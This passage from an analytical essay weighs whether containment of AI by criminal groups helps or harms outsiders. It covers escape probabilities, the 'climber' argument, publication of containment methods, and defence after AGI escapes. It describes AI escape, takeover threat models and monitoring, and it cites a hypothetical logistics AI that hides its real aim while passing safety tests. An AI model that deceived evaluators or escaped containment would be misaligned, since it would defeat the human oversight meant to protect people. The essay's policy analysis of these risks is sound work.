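They hope that some research can avoid the tradeoff, and they name AI control, which develops ways to monitor and restrict untrusted models, as one promising direction. This reasoning makes sense for a company worried about its customers, since restricting a model doesn't make it more obedient to them. It is weaker when the developer is a gang. Containment may let the gang survive using its AI even though it won't make the AI obedient, so some of the tradeoff remains.

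How much remains depends on what the group would have done without good containment. If it would not have trained an AGI, better containment only harms everyone else, because it leads to new crimes and adds a small risk of escape where there was none.

If the group would have run the system anyway, the comparison is between a limited crime and an uncontrolled AGI. The fraud ring's invented figures illustrate the difference, assuming that its victims lose what it gains. Without containment, the ring takes $10 million a year and has a 10% chance of an escape that does $1 billion of harm to strangers, so the expected harm to outsiders is $110 million a year. With containment, the ring takes $5 million and the chance of an escape is 2%, so the expected harm is $25 million. Containment leaves outsiders $85 million better off, but the ring would prefer to go without it because it ends up $3.4 million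 worse off.

On these figures, one uncontained ring does as much expected harm as 4.4 contained ones. If better containment led more than 4.4 times as many rings to run an AGI, outsiders would be worse off overall.

Whether the rest of the world should want the armed group's containment to work depends mostly on how bad an escape would be. Suppose the group will run its system either way, and reliable containment lets it kill 40 more people a year but cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 2%. Containment then saves lives on balance only if an escape would kill more than 500 people on average (40 ÷ 0.08). Someone who expects escapes to resemble the agent that asked a chatbot about France should therefore hope containment fails. But even a 1% chance that an escape would kill all eight billion people brings the average to at least 80 million deaths, and anyone who believes the chance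 is that high should hope containment works.

The omnicidal cell and everyone else want opposite things, so outsiders should want containment to work only when an informed cell would release the AI. In the earlier example, containment raised the cell's chance of killing nearly everyone from 15.5% to about 19%, so outsiders should have wanted it to fail.

If the AI is weak, an escape does little harm, and containment mainly helps the criminals. A stronger AI makes an escape worse, but it could also make the crimes worse. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which more and more people own AGIs that follow orders, until a vicious owner orders an attack before anyone else can. In that case misuse could be as bad as an AI takeover.

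A group that has only containment is less likely to get that far, because misuse on such a scale needs an AI that cooperates throughout a long plan. This is a good reason to prefer criminals who contain their AI to criminals who don't, at least when the AI is powerful and they would have used it anyway, but it does little to justify helping more criminals gain control of such an AI.

### The climber who is sure to fall

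Good containment might also make the eventual failure worse. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. The system will fail at some point.
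2. The more powerful we expect it to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect it to have at that point.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

The three philosophers use "failure" to mean something large, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If all four premises hold, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

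The puzzle applies fairly well to a small group. Suppose a gang's AI keeps improving, and the damage it could do outside starts at $1 million and doubles every six months. If containment fails after six months, the AI does $2 million of damage, compared with about $1 billion if it fails after five years. A gang careful enough to delay the escape would therefore cause a much larger disaster than a careless one.

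The gang might never have the disaster, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to prevent one, for three reasons. Safety depends on people and devices that can only be made so reliable. Near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad moment would be enough for a disaster. A group of six with one tired person on duty has all three problems.

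But a gang's container only has to last as long as the gang does. The earlier assumption was a 20% yearly chance that something else ends the business. If the AI then stays switched off, a 10% yearly chance of an escape means that about a third of such gangs would lose control before they broke up. With a 2% chance, only about one in twelve would. This is a much better answer to the first premise than trusting the gang's competence, though it depends on someone turning the AI off.

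Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the second premise also has a limit. Once a climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. They think AI may be different, because it could do things worse than killing everyone. But if the gang's AGI could already kill everyone in its first month, delaying its escape would mostly give people more time. The argument is strongest for a system that is only moderately dangerous but improving quickly.

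Another reply is that a serious failure teaches people more than a slight one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to every later climb in AI power. A gang would also try to hide its failures, large or small, so other people might learn nothing from them. For the same reason, the world couldn't rely on early escapes to warn it while the damage was still small.

A company could argue that the benefits of its AI, such as new medicines, outweigh the danger, though Cappelen and colleagues consider that a gamble. Outsiders can't make that argument for a fraud ring's AI, because they get none of the benefits.

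The most useful reply is that some measures both make a failure less likely and limit the harm if one happens. Handles fixed to the rock make the climber less likely to fall, and she can grab one if she does. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles might be a good idea even if she climbs higher with them. Some forms of containment are more like handles than chalk. Restoring the machine after every job makes an escape less likely and also stops the AI from improving through experience. Limiting its memory or speed could work in a similar way. A monitor is closer to chalk if it only lets the gang run a stronger system for longer.

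In an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues, one reader asked whether their argument assumes its conclusion, and observed that it overlooks the measure many safety advocates want, a halt to development. A halt would keep the danger from arising. Governments could perhaps impose one on companies, but they would have to find a hidden gang before they could stop it.

### Whether to publish containment methods

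Careful developers need to know how to contain AI, and the laboratories' failures in 2026 showed that even the largest still had much to learn. If developers publish what they learn, criminals can read it too.

Publishing most knowledge about containment probably does more good than harm. Sandboxes and the principle of least privilege have been public for decades. A small criminal group mainly lacks people, discipline and outside help, which it can't get from a paper. An honest start-up or a laboratory with a security team can do much more with the same paper. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on defence against hostile AI, proposes using AI to spread the best safety measures to less careful laboratories, academics and open-source projects. The simplest way to reach them is to publish widely.

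Accounts of failure may also help by discouraging groups that overrate their containers. But a tool that looks better than it is could encourage them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a similar danger with alignment methods, which could work well enough to make people careless but not well enough to be safe.

A tool that replaces staff is a harder case. Software that could reliably watch an AGI around the clock would save a gang the four or five people it would otherwise need. Publication normally can't fix a shortage of people, but publishing this software could. An honest developer with six employees would want the same software for the same reason. One compromise would be to publish the principles and the test results but offer the monitoring as a service to customers who identify themselves. This would keep out most criminals, but also some honest people who can't or won't use the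 service, and it would stop working once someone leaked the software.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want papers on alignment to include a short assessment of whether the method helps irresponsible or malicious people. Papers on containment could include one too. It would have to cover who can't contain an AI today but could with the new method, and whether those people would otherwise have gone without an AI. A method that needs twenty trained staff would pass easily. A free program that anyone can install would need more thought, but might still pass if many careful developers were waiting for it.

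### More time, but perhaps fewer signs

Containment slows a group down, which gives the police longer to find it. Suppose the police have a 20% chance each year of finding a group whose project takes one year. If containment stretches the project to three years and nothing else changes, their chance of finding the group in time rises to 49%.

However, containment may also change how visible the group is. If a ring has ten people reading messages, any of them might talk. The group would also have to recruit more people and buy more equipment. But a contained AI doesn't break into strangers' computers, which is how outsiders might otherwise first hear of it. Outsiders would see very little of an armed group that kept one offline machine in a back room.

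If isolation cut the yearly chance of discovery from 20% to 8%, the police would have a 22% chance of finding the group over three years, hardly better than the 20% they had over one. Below about 7% a year, the slow project would be less likely to be discovered than the fast one. The authorities can therefore expect more time but not necessarily more signs of the project, and the extra time helps only if they look for the right things. Informers and financial records seem more promising than network traffic, at least for groups that stay offline.

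### A thousand containers

All of this applies to one group at a time. If a thousand groups each have a 99% chance of keeping control, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. At least one failure is nearly certain, and the expected number of failures is ten.

| Number of groups | At least one failure if each is 90% reliable | If each is 99% reliable | If each is 99.99% reliable |
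|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Whether better containment is still worth having depends on how much damage one failure can do. If each escape causes limited damage, raising reliability from 90% to 99% prevents nine tenths of the expected damage, however many groups there are. If the world might not recover from a single escape, the same improvement is valuable with ten groups but almost worthless with a thousand, because at least one would almost certainly still fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that one person releasing a capable AI without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control, which may then be irreversible. Its real example, an agent called ChaosGPT that somebody instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, so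 the claim is about future systems.

With a thousand groups, better containment would delay escapes, but not by long enough to allow much preparation. If each group had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI in a year, and new groups replaced those that failed, an AI would escape about every four days. At 1%, one would escape about every five weeks.

These figures assume that the groups fail independently. If they all used the same published container, and it had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw but was otherwise perfect, there would be a 99% chance of no escapes and a 1% chance that every system could escape. The average number of escapes would still be ten, but this would be a much better situation if one escape is as bad as a thousand.

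If Byrnes's guess of tens of thousands of capable actors is roughly right, no plausible improvement in criminals' containment would be enough to prevent a failure. Reducing the number of groups would help more. Going from a thousand groups to ten, each 99% reliable, lowers the chance of a failure from near certainty to about 10%, and also prevents the crimes the other 990 would have committed with AI they controlled.

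### Defence after an escape

If some escapes are inevitable, the remaining hope is that AGIs with good owners could stop the AGIs that get out. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that they could. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international cooperation or a more resilient society to solve these problems. The other options are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct. He thinks people are unlikely to carry them out.

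In another essay, which Max Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes lists what an out-of-control AGI could do that a good one couldn't. It could steal, lie, manipulate institutions and start wars, and it wouldn't need many different people to agree on a plan.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the legal side of this disadvantage. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little on anyone else's. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but that might start a war. The essay adds that an attacker may need to win in only one area, if that area is enough for a takeover.

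The same essay offers more hope for defences in several imperfect layers. It describes a hypothetical logistics AI that passes its safety tests while hiding its real aim. Outside security monitors notice odd traffic between its servers and some warehouses, and people isolate it in time. Defenders also have lawful access to money, staff and the authorities, and the public is more likely to believe them. The essay concludes that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, which seems right, since the example, including its outcome, is invented.

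Gruetzemacher is hopeful for a different reason. He argues that people don't have to outwit a superintelligence if they build systems that depend on physical and mathematical limits it can't get around. Examples include power supplies that people can shut off by hand and robots that obey only cryptographically authorised commands. Such measures could make some losses of control reversible, though still very damaging. Stocks of food and medicine would make it easier for a government to order a shutdown, because fewer people would die from it. People could take all of these measures without finding the gang first.

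*My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, also expects defenders to keep up. It argues that if the world's strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This is a fair objection to stories in which only the attacker's technology improves. But defenders would need time and the consent of a great many people to equip every building, whereas an escaped AI could do harm without anyone's consent and without reaching every building.

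The defenders' chances therefore depend heavily on whether they get a head start. If Greenblatt is right that large developers will be more than a year ahead of small groups, governments could use that year to prepare, provided the large developers have kept control of their own systems.
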